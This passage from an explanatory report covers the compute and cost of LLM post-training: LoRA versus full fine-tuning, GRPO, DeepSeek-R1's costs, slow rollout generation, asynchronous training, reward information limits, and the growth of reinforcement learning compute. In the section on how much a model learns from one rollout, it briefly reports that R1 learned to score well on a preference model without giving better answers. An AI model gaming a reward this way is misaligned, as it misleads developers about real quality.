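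Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it published enough detail for others to check it. Baseten (2025), another company that hosts models, found the same pattern when training a model to write clinical notes. LoRA at ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples with about 1,000 output tokens each, while rank 8 and above kept up.

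LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, its loss rose more as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help. This is probably because training a product of two matrices is less stable or efficient with large batches than training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so the difference matters little to a developer who isn't in a hurry. But the usual way to finish a run sooner is to use more chips and larger batches, which may work less well for LoRA.

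Results depend heavily on which parts of the network get adapters. The original paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, but most of a model's weights are in other blocks, called MLPs, which process each token separately. Adapters on the attention matrices alone learned more slowly than MLP adapters, even with as many trained numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention adapters with 250 million trained numbers did worse than MLP adapters with 240 million. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters gave no further benefit.

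In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and very short runs seemed to need a factor of about 15. The lab has no adequate theory of why. The difference has probably distorted many comparisons, because people often switch to LoRA without raising the learning rate and conclude that LoRA works badly. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found a similar problem with newer variants of LoRA. Many had been reported to outperform plain LoRA, but the methods reached similar accuracy once each had a well-chosen learning rate.

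*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random starts per method. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, an apparent exception to the findings above. The learning rates, fixed in advance, had the recommended ratio of ten to one, but both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, which is more than enough to account for the gap. I would not read much into the 2-point lead, but LoRA was clearly more sensitive to the learning rate here.

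 In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab found the reverse, with LoRA doing well over a wider range of learning rates.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with the same optimiser as in its pretraining and found that full fine-tuning generally learned more than LoRA for a given amount of forgetting. This casts doubt on one reason some developers prefer LoRA, which is that they expect it to disturb a model's existing abilities less. An influential earlier comparison had used only the learning rate at which the model learned most with each method, while the 2026 paper also tried lower rates.

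### How small can a useful update be?

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. It attributes this to how little information each rollout's reward carries. Two other projects show that such training can take little money and few trained parameters.

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning with LoRA to a model with 1.5 billion weights. They used two L40S chips, which rent for about $1 an hour each. Training their best model cost $8, so it took about four hours, and evaluating it cost another $1. The trained model solved 43% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 23% for the starting model. All the paper's experiments together cost $526.

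AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the improvement is from 7 correct answers to 13. *Tina* is good evidence that $9 of training can improve a small model that can already reason. The starting model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and the $9 doesn't include any of that earlier training.

Even at rank 1, low-rank adaptation trains about 3 million numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta's research lab FAIR trained far fewer in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They fixed a few patterns of change for each weight matrix in advance, based on the matrix's strongest directions and some random numbers. Training then set only how much of each pattern to add, and many matrices could share the same settings. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 91%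 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

The size of this gain depends on the starting score, and the paper gives two. The model's score before this training is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the results table, which takes its baseline from another study. With the higher baseline, most of the gain disappears. The results on harder benchmarks are more convincing. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the model's score rose from 40.3% to 53.2% when 196 numbers were trained, and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained.

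Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. With 13 trained parameters it reached 83% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning makes the model imitate every token of an example, so the adapter also has to store wording that is irrelevant to getting the answer right.

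The results cover only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Shrinking the adapter from millions of parameters to 13, or 26 bytes, also saves very little compute, because the model still has to generate its rollouts and the forward and backward passes still go through billions of frozen weights.

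### What can small updates teach?

Thirteen numbers are too few to hold a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues think the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by getting it to write longer solutions. In *Tina*, Wang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that LoRA quickly teaches the format of good reasoning while leaving the model's knowledge largely unchanged. Neither team has proved this, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Small updates work well when the model needs a consistent tone, a fixed output format or a narrow skill it already partly has, such as turning a consultation into a clinical note.

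Learning new facts takes more trainable weights, because one fact usually doesn't help a model predict another, but LoRA can still add some knowledge. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 0.484 out of 1 on questions about events after its original training data ended. Training all the weights on newer text raised the score only to 0.540. LoRA achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. Adapters of these ranks are large, though. At rank 256, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 700 million trained weights, equal to 9% of the model's own.

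Adding a large body of knowledge takes many more tokens, and the cost rises in proportion. Olmo 3's mid-training stage, for example, used 100 billion tokens. Training all the weights of the 70-billion-weight model on that many would take about 29,000 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $58,000, which is 10,000 times as much as fully fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens.

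## What makes reinforcement learning expensive or slow?

Reinforcement learning costs more per token than fine-tuning and takes longer, mostly because the model has to generate its rollouts during the run.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Many recent runs use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, an older method that trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO compares the model's attempts at the same task with each other, so it doesn't need the second network.

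A step begins with a batch of tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and a program scores the attempts. Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's average reward is 0.25. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training will encourage or discourage it:

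advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Gradient steps make every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. Changing a token's probability beyond a certain limit doesn't improve the training objective any further. The trainer then sends the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

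If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even though generating it took as much compute as generating a useful one. Developers therefore have to keep finding tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes another 6. The total is 8 × N × D, a third more than pretraining on the same number of tokens. (DeepSeek also ran each rollout through a frozen reference copy of the model to measure how far training had moved it, which adds 2 more.)

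For the 70-billion-weight model in the fine-tuning example, a step with 512 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each takes 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about as much as the company's entire LoRA job. A thousand such steps take 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, still less than 0.05% of the model's pretraining compute. Based on FLOP alone, a run of this size would seem to cost very little.

### What did DeepSeek-R1 cost?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to the base version of DeepSeek-V3. The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, and raised first-try accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained R1, the model meant for users, with fine-tuning and two more stages of reinforcement learning.

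The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists the costs. The table adds V3's pretraining for comparison.

| | H800 chips | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | not stated | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
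| R1 | 512 | 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Pretraining of V3 | 2,048 | about 1,300 | 2.66 million | $5.3 million |

Turning V3 into R1 took 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining V3. The total excludes salaries and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

DeepSeek's cluster had 512 chips, which it wrote as "64*8". Some reports say 648, probably because the asterisk was dropped. The total of 101,000 GPU-hours matches 512 chips running for 198 hours, whereas 648 chips would give 128,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, gives the right number of chips but mentions only the 80-hour run, which accounts for $82,000 of the total cost.

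R1-Zero's training used a lot of chip time for little arithmetic. Its 10,400 steps produced 5.3 million rollouts, which Epoch AI estimated from a chart in DeepSeek's paper to average about 4,000 tokens. By the 8-FLOP rule, that comes to 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of V3's pretraining compute, but the run took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Each GPU-hour therefore did about a twentieth as much arithmetic, which implies utilisation near 1%, compared with 23% in pretraining. The average length is uncertain because responses grew longer late in the run, but even an average of 10,000 tokens would put utilisation at about 3%.

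Epoch AI estimated R1's cost before DeepSeek published these details. It guessed 65,536 rollouts per step, 128 times the actual number, but its estimate of about $1 million for R1-Zero was only five times the actual cost. The errors partly cancelled because Epoch AI also assumed that the chips would be about as efficient as in pretraining, as it considered utilisation of around 5% unrealistically low.

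### Why does generation use chips so badly?

In pretraining, the whole text is available in advance, so a chip can read a block of weights from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the active weights again for every new token.

A model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes of memory. A chip that reads roughly 3 terabytes a second from memory and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second takes nearly 5 milliseconds to read the weights, but only 0.014 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A chip working on a single rollout therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

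Generating many rollouts at once helps a great deal, since they can all share each reading of the weights. But the chip also has to store and reread intermediate results for every earlier token of every rollout. These take up more memory as the rollouts get longer, which limits how many fit on the chip. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory speed as the main constraint on generation for this reason. (Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 is unusual here, because its form of attention takes less memory and more arithmetic on long texts.)

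*PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the time a model spends reading and writing tokens during software tasks, where it reads files and command output. In one interval, writing accounted for 3% of the tokens but 74% of the time, and reading accounted for the rest. Writing was about 80 times slower per token than reading.

Rollouts also vary widely in length, so chips that start with equal shares of the work finish at different times. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median generation time of 5 seconds on one workload, while the slowest 1% of requests took at least 86 seconds. Across the paper's workloads, the generating chips sat idle for 17% to 57% of the generation phase. *BatchGen* (2026) describes runs with 256 rollouts on 16 chips, in which the last eight or fewer rollouts, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30% to 80% of the generation time.

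Better scheduling can't shorten a step much while the step has to wait for its longest response. When Gholipour and colleagues gave a scheduler the exact length of every response in advance, its time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's. Moving other work away from the chips with the longest responses, and abandoning a long response once enough others in its group had finished, together cut the time per step by 21–22% on long reasoning problems, with similar rewards.

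Generation takes up more of each step as responses get longer. *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of the step, training took 21–23%, and scoring took the rest. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

### How quickly can one step follow another?

DeepSeek served R1 to users at about 50 tokens a second, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes. If every step has to wait for one such rollout, 1,000 steps take 23 days, however many chips the developer owns.

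Extra chips allow more rollouts to run in parallel, but the model still has to generate each rollout one token at a time. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of chips generating rollouts from 16 to 24, generation time fell by only 10.3%. They estimated that even with unlimited chips, generating a batch would take 216 seconds, longer than the 164 seconds needed to train on it. Splitting the model across more chips can speed up a single rollout somewhat. *BatchGen* does this for the last few long rollouts and also uses lower-precision arithmetic, which together save 5–10% of the generation time.

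DeepSeek avoided much of the waiting by generating rollouts in bulk. Each round produced 8,192 rollouts, which the trainer split into 16 batches, one for each update. R1-Zero therefore needed only 650 rounds of generation, one about every 18 minutes. If one rollout in every round reached the length limit (32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that), generating those rollouts at 50 tokens a second would have taken 143 of the run's 198 hours. The actual time was probably lower, because DeepSeek sped up generation by having the model guess several tokens ahead and then check them together. If DeepSeek had generated a new round for every update, the same waits would have totaled 96 days.

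The number of steps matters as much as the length of the rollouts. The July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that strong gains often come in as few as ten steps. At 33 minutes each, ten steps take five and a half hours, so a short run on a skill the model nearly has can finish in a day. A long run that waits for every rollout to finish can take as long as pretraining.

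### What does asynchronous training cost?

The drawback of generating rollouts in bulk is that they become outdated as the model trains. By the last of DeepSeek's 16 updates, the trainer was using rollouts from weights that were 15 updates old. Such staleness is normal in asynchronous training, where one set of chips generates rollouts continuously while another trains on whichever ones have finished, so neither has to stop at the end of each step.

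Suppose that rollouts take 33 minutes and enough of them finish for the trainer to make an update every three minutes. A thousand updates then take about two days, instead of the 23 they would take if the trainer waited for new rollouts before each update. But by the time a rollout finishes, the weights it started with are 11 updates old.

Developers of large open models now use asynchronous training. *GLM-5* (2026) describes fully asynchronous training on long agent tasks, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses it for some of the specialist models in its training. When new weights arrive in *K2-Horizon*'s system, they interrupt every unfinished rollout, which then continues under the new weights. A long rollout can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the model, with later tokens coming from newer versions. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) keeps long rollouts but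 excludes their oldest tokens from the gradient.

Sending out updated weights can take much less data than the model's size suggests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained a coding model with about a trillion weights. At 2 bytes per weight, a full copy would be about 2 terabytes. Cursor sent only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to a few gigabytes per step, and was able to use chips in both the United States and Europe for generation.

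Stale rollouts can make training unstable, because they show what an older version of the model did and how well that worked. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights and varied how many updates passed before the chips generating rollouts received new weights. The largest learning rate that kept training stable fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. Above that rate, rewards improved for a while and then collapsed.

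Smaller updates could cancel the gain in the example above. If the developer has to make each update 11 times smaller because of a lag of 11 updates, 11 quick updates move the weights about as far as one slow update.

That is close to the worst case, since Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without any correction for stale data. *GAC* (2026) tests a correction with rollouts 16 updates old. With it, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 53.7% on reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% when trained on fresh rollouts. Other methods designed for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower, and plain GRPO collapsed at a lag of 32 updates. So a moderate lag need not reduce accuracy much, but developers have to work to prevent larger losses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also finds that a larger lag slows early training, which matters most in a short run.

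Small numerical differences can also destabilize training. The chips that generate outputs and the chips that train the model run different software, so they may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical model weights. Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division in one number format made training diverge after about a hundred steps.

Asynchronous training saves much more calendar time than money. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, generating a batch took 4.5 to 5.7 times as long as training on it, so the training chips spent most of their time waiting. Gholipour and colleagues found that the share of generating time spent idle rose from 17.1% to 26.5% when they allowed rollouts to be up to two steps old, because the extra requests piled up on chips that were already busy.

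### Waiting for tools and tests

Rollouts take even longer when the model has to act as well as write. *Sandman* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software tasks. The system first creates a sandbox, an isolated computer with the right version of a code base. The model edits files and runs commands there over many turns. The trainer then extracts the model's changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs tests to set the reward.

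*Li²SAO* (2026) limits each coding rollout to 300 turns and one hour. If every training step had to wait for a rollout that used the full hour, 1,000 steps would take about 42 days.

Each tool call can take several seconds, during which a chip working on only one rollout sits idle. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) runs many rollouts at once, so that the chips can work on some while others wait. This works well for short, predictable delays but less well for failures. *RollArt* (2025) reports that when environments timed out, rollouts took 513 seconds on average, and resetting the environment accounted for 78% of that time.

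The sandboxes also add a cost that GPU-hours don't include, because they run mostly on ordinary processors. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes per cluster. It also saves the state of unfinished rollouts, because repeating a long one after a hardware failure is expensive.

Some delays come from the task itself. If a task is to run an experiment that takes a day, the reward takes at least a day to arrive. A developer can run thousands of experiments in parallel and keep updating the model on older results, but the model can't learn from the new experiments until they finish.

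### How much can a model learn from one rollout?

After this work, the reward may be a single pass or fail. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this makes reinforcement learning extremely inefficient.

Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning can supply per token. In pretraining, every token shows the model what should have come next. The tokeniser can produce about 100,000 different tokens, so identifying one takes at most 16 or 17 bits. A model that already predicts text well gains less than this from each token, about 3 bits for most of the run.

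A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most 1 bit per rollout. The exact limit depends on the probability of success, p:

bits per rollout = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout, when the model's success rate is 50%. At a 1% success rate, the maximum is only 0.08 bits, because failure is expected. If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. If it is a million tokens long, which Ord considers a reasonable guess for the hardest tasks models could manage in 2025, the model gets at most a millionth of a bit per token.

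DeepSeek's figures give a sense of the scale. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could supply at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, or 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining text supplied about 5.5 terabytes. Per GPU-hour, that is about 17 million bits in pretraining and 53 in reinforcement learning. (The LoRA rule in the previous section assumed 1 bit per token instead of 3, but a factor of three hardly matters here.)

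Yet those 0.7 megabytes were enough for R1-Zero's large gain on AIME. Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear how far the number of bits limits what a model can learn.

One way around the limit is to give more detailed rewards, such as a score based on how many tests a program passes. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. An 11-level score carries at most 3.5 bits. Even a 32-bit number at the end of a 100,000-token rollout would supply only 0.0003 bits per token, about a ten-thousandth of the pretraining figure. More elaborate rewards can also be easier to exploit. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used rewards from a preference model for only 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led R1 to score well without giving better answers.

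Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, is much more efficient than reinforcement learning because it provides a target for every token. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on the 800,000 examples from R1's second round of fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that these examples average roughly 8,000 tokens each, or about 6.4 billion tokens in all. Training a 7-billion-weight model on that text twice takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost less than $1,000 at the efficiency of V3's pretraining. In a newer variant called on-policy distillation, the student model generates the rollout and the teacher model provides its own probabilities for each token. Solar Open 2's developers used this method to combine several specialist models into one.

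Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained, however. Developers can train the teacher with reinforcement learning once and then cheaply train other models to imitate it, but this doesn't make the teacher's own reinforcement learning more efficient.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that doesn't need a stronger teacher, because the model in effect teaches itself. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the final reward will hardly reflect the mistake. Cursor's system inserts a hint just before the bad call, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. This provides a training signal for each token at the point of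 error.

This answers Ord's objection well for mistakes that the system can locate and describe. It is less useful when nobody knows which of several hundred decisions made a project fail. Cursor uses it alongside ordinary rewards for the whole rollout and doesn't report how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from it.

The most basic objection to Ord's argument is that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that pretraining supplies many bits, but that most of them concern the exact wording of web pages, which has little to do with solving a given task. A pass or fail result is only one bit, but it directly concerns what the developer wants.

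According to the essay, fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model a target for every token. If bits per token were what mattered, it should work far better. The essay is speculative by its own account and gives no figures for the comparison, but the results of Morris and colleagues support the same conclusion. The 196 trained numbers that improved their Qwen model's mathematics fit in under a kilobyte, and a change that small doesn't need a training signal that carries much information.

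Ord accepts that some bits are worth more than others and that this could weaken the argument considerably. The essay accepts that reinforcement learning works only on a model that is already close to succeeding. A model that never completes a task gets no useful signal from it, so developers first use mid-training to raise its success rate. These concessions bring the two positions closer together. A few bits can be enough to make a model reliable at something it already does occasionally, but teaching it a language or a science from pass-or-fail rewards would be hopeless.

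Reinforcement learning gets less information from the same compute and time as tasks get longer. A rollout with ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times as much compute and about ten times as long to generate, but a pass-or-fail test at the end still provides at most one bit of information.

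## How much training compute has gone to reinforcement learning since 2024?

In early 2024, pretraining took 67% of the combined compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, and post-training took 5%. By the last quarter of 2026, pretraining took 7% and post-training, including reinforcement learning, took 55%. Lambert showed these figures in a talk in November 2026. They come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, and the figures for the later quarters are estimates.

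Evidence about individual models is much patchier. In the table, "disclosed" figures come from the developer, "estimated" figures are outsiders' calculations, and "inferred" figures depend on an interpretation of an ambiguous statement.

| Date | Model | What is known | Compared with pretraining | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% of GPU-hours | Disclosed |
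| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Ten times as much as o1 | Not known | Ratio disclosed; inferred to mean reinforcement learning |
| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 GPU-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | "Pretraining scale" | About equal | Disclosed, without units |
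| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Less total training compute than GPT-4.5 | Not known | Estimated |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Over 10% of cost | Disclosed |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | All post-training | Over 100% | Disclosed |
| March 2026 | Composer 2 (Cursor) | All of Cursor's own training | About 300% | Disclosed |
| 2026 | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 | Not known | Disclosed |
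| 2026 | Most Claude models (Anthropic) | Under 10²⁶ FLOP for all stages together | Not known | Disclosed |

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, made reasoning models widely known. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, it showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1 and came out only four months later.

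The presenters didn't say what kind of training the chart covered. Epoch AI infers that it was most likely reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on competition mathematics. If the chart had counted pretraining, that version would have had hardly any and would have scored much lower.

A tenfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting point, which OpenAI didn't publish, so in May 2025 Epoch AI looked at similar models from developers that disclosed more. Nvidia had reported using 140,000 H100-hours to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra with reinforcement learning. That model has 253 billion weights and is derived from Llama 3.1 405B. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, the training took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.4% of the original Llama model's pretraining compute.

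The 30% utilisation figure is an assumption based on pretraining. DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero imply utilisation nearer 1%. At that level, Llama-Nemotron's reinforcement learning would have used only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Microsoft used far less compute for reinforcement learning on Phi-4-reasoning. It ran 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. Epoch AI guessed from a chart that an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, or about 460 million tokens in total. At the usual six FLOP per weight per token, that comes to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with 14 billion weights.

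Both models did well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron's scores were close to those of R1 and o1. But their reinforcement learning compute is a poor guide to how much o1 or o3 needed, because both models could already reason when reinforcement learning began. Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used text from OpenAI's o3-mini, so other companies had already supplied most of the compute behind that ability.

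Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were rushing to increase their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. At DeepSeek's prices, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI took Amodei's comments as a sign that no company had come near that scale yet.

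### Did growth hit the ceiling that Epoch AI forecast?

Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. It estimated that the largest training runs used somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning could grow faster than that while it was a small share of a run, but once it became a large share, its compute could grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI thought this might happen within a year, and that progress in reasoning models might then slow down.

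If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold in a year. If the ceiling rises fourfold in that year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250. Epoch AI's rough baseline was its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1/170 of 10²⁶ FLOP. At these rates, that gap would close in about 11 months.

DeepSeek later published details that put R1-Zero's compute at roughly a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. Correcting the baseline adds ten months to the forecast if compute is measured in FLOP, but less than four months if it is measured in GPU-hours, because Epoch AI's cost estimate was only five times too high. GPU-hours are the better measure here because the supply of chips and the time available limit a developer before the number of operations does.

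When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at pretraining scale on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. A chart at the launch showed about the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. xAI gave no figures in FLOP or GPU-hours, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison.

Epoch AI believes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI got more from an extra dollar of post-training than from an extra dollar of pretraining, but it couldn't yet scale post-training enough to match GPT-4.5's total compute. Limits on time and on compute for experiments would also have made it harder to scale post-training on a model with as much pretraining as GPT-4.5.

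SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. Some observers think o3 started from the later GPT-4.1, in which case pretraining contributed a little to those gains.

DeepSeek increased its post-training compute more slowly. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 puts post-training at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If that refers to V3's original pretraining run, post-training took at least 270,000 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1 eleven months earlier. The V3.2 figure is a lower limit, but it doesn't suggest tenfold growth every few months.

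If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had little room left to increase post-training compute by taking it from pretraining. Post-training already used 55% of all their compute, and moving every pretraining chip to it would increase that amount by only an eighth. Faster growth now has to come from an increase in total compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026).

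If total compute grew at those same rates from early 2024 to late 2026, it rose by a factor of 20 to 45. Post-training's share also rose elevenfold, so post-training compute grew by a factor of roughly 230 to 500, or by a factor of seven to ten each year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because a dollar buys more computation each year, but it is far below 1,000 times a year.

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, IT之家 reports, apparently including reinforcement learning. At the earlier pace of a tenfold increase every four months, reinforcement learning alone would have passed that level by December 2026. Five such increases fit into the 20 months after o3's release, enough to go from R1-Zero's 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to 6 × 10²⁶. o3 probably used much more than R1-Zero, so the projection from its actual level would be higher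 still.

So the growth did slow, as Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI also suggested that progress might then slow, but that has less support, partly because pretraining sped up. On the same assumptions as above, the compute for pretraining still grew two- to fivefold while its share fell to about a tenth of what it was. Base models have also improved much faster lately. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to 13 of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code base, so the figures measure how well the models predict code, and the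 second line covers less than a year.

### What do Cursor's models add to the record?

Cursor, the code-editor company, has reported the clearest cases of post-training taking more compute than pretraining. In February 2026 it announced that it had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5, using the same base model as Composer 1, and that post-training had taken more compute than pretraining the base model.

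For Composer 2, Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor chose it after testing candidate models on their knowledge of Cursor's own code, their general coding knowledge, and their ability to track a program's state. It also considered how fast they would run.

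Cursor then trained the model in two stages. It first continued pretraining on mostly code, using passages of 32,000 tokens and then, more briefly, passages of up to 256,000, and ended this stage with a short round of fine-tuning. In the second stage, it used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, updating all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. When the model came out, Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute.

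That ratio allows a rough estimate of Cursor's training compute. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor's three quarters of the total would be three times that, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Post-training overtook pretraining here partly because the base model took little compute to train for its quality.

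Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. The increase suggests that compute grew, but not by how much, because tasks differ in length and in how many attempts the model makes. Composer learns to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so Cursor selects and creates harder tasks as the run continues.

Cursor is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times the total compute. It built three earlier models on base models that were older or made by others, and it evidently expects more from a new base model than from another round of post-training on Kimi K2.5.

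### Why are the shares so hard to compare?

R1-Zero's training run used 0.2% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining but 3.8% as many GPU-hours, so a run's share can depend heavily on the unit. GPU-hours are the better measure of what a run cost. Most published comparisons use FLOP, which outsiders can estimate more easily.

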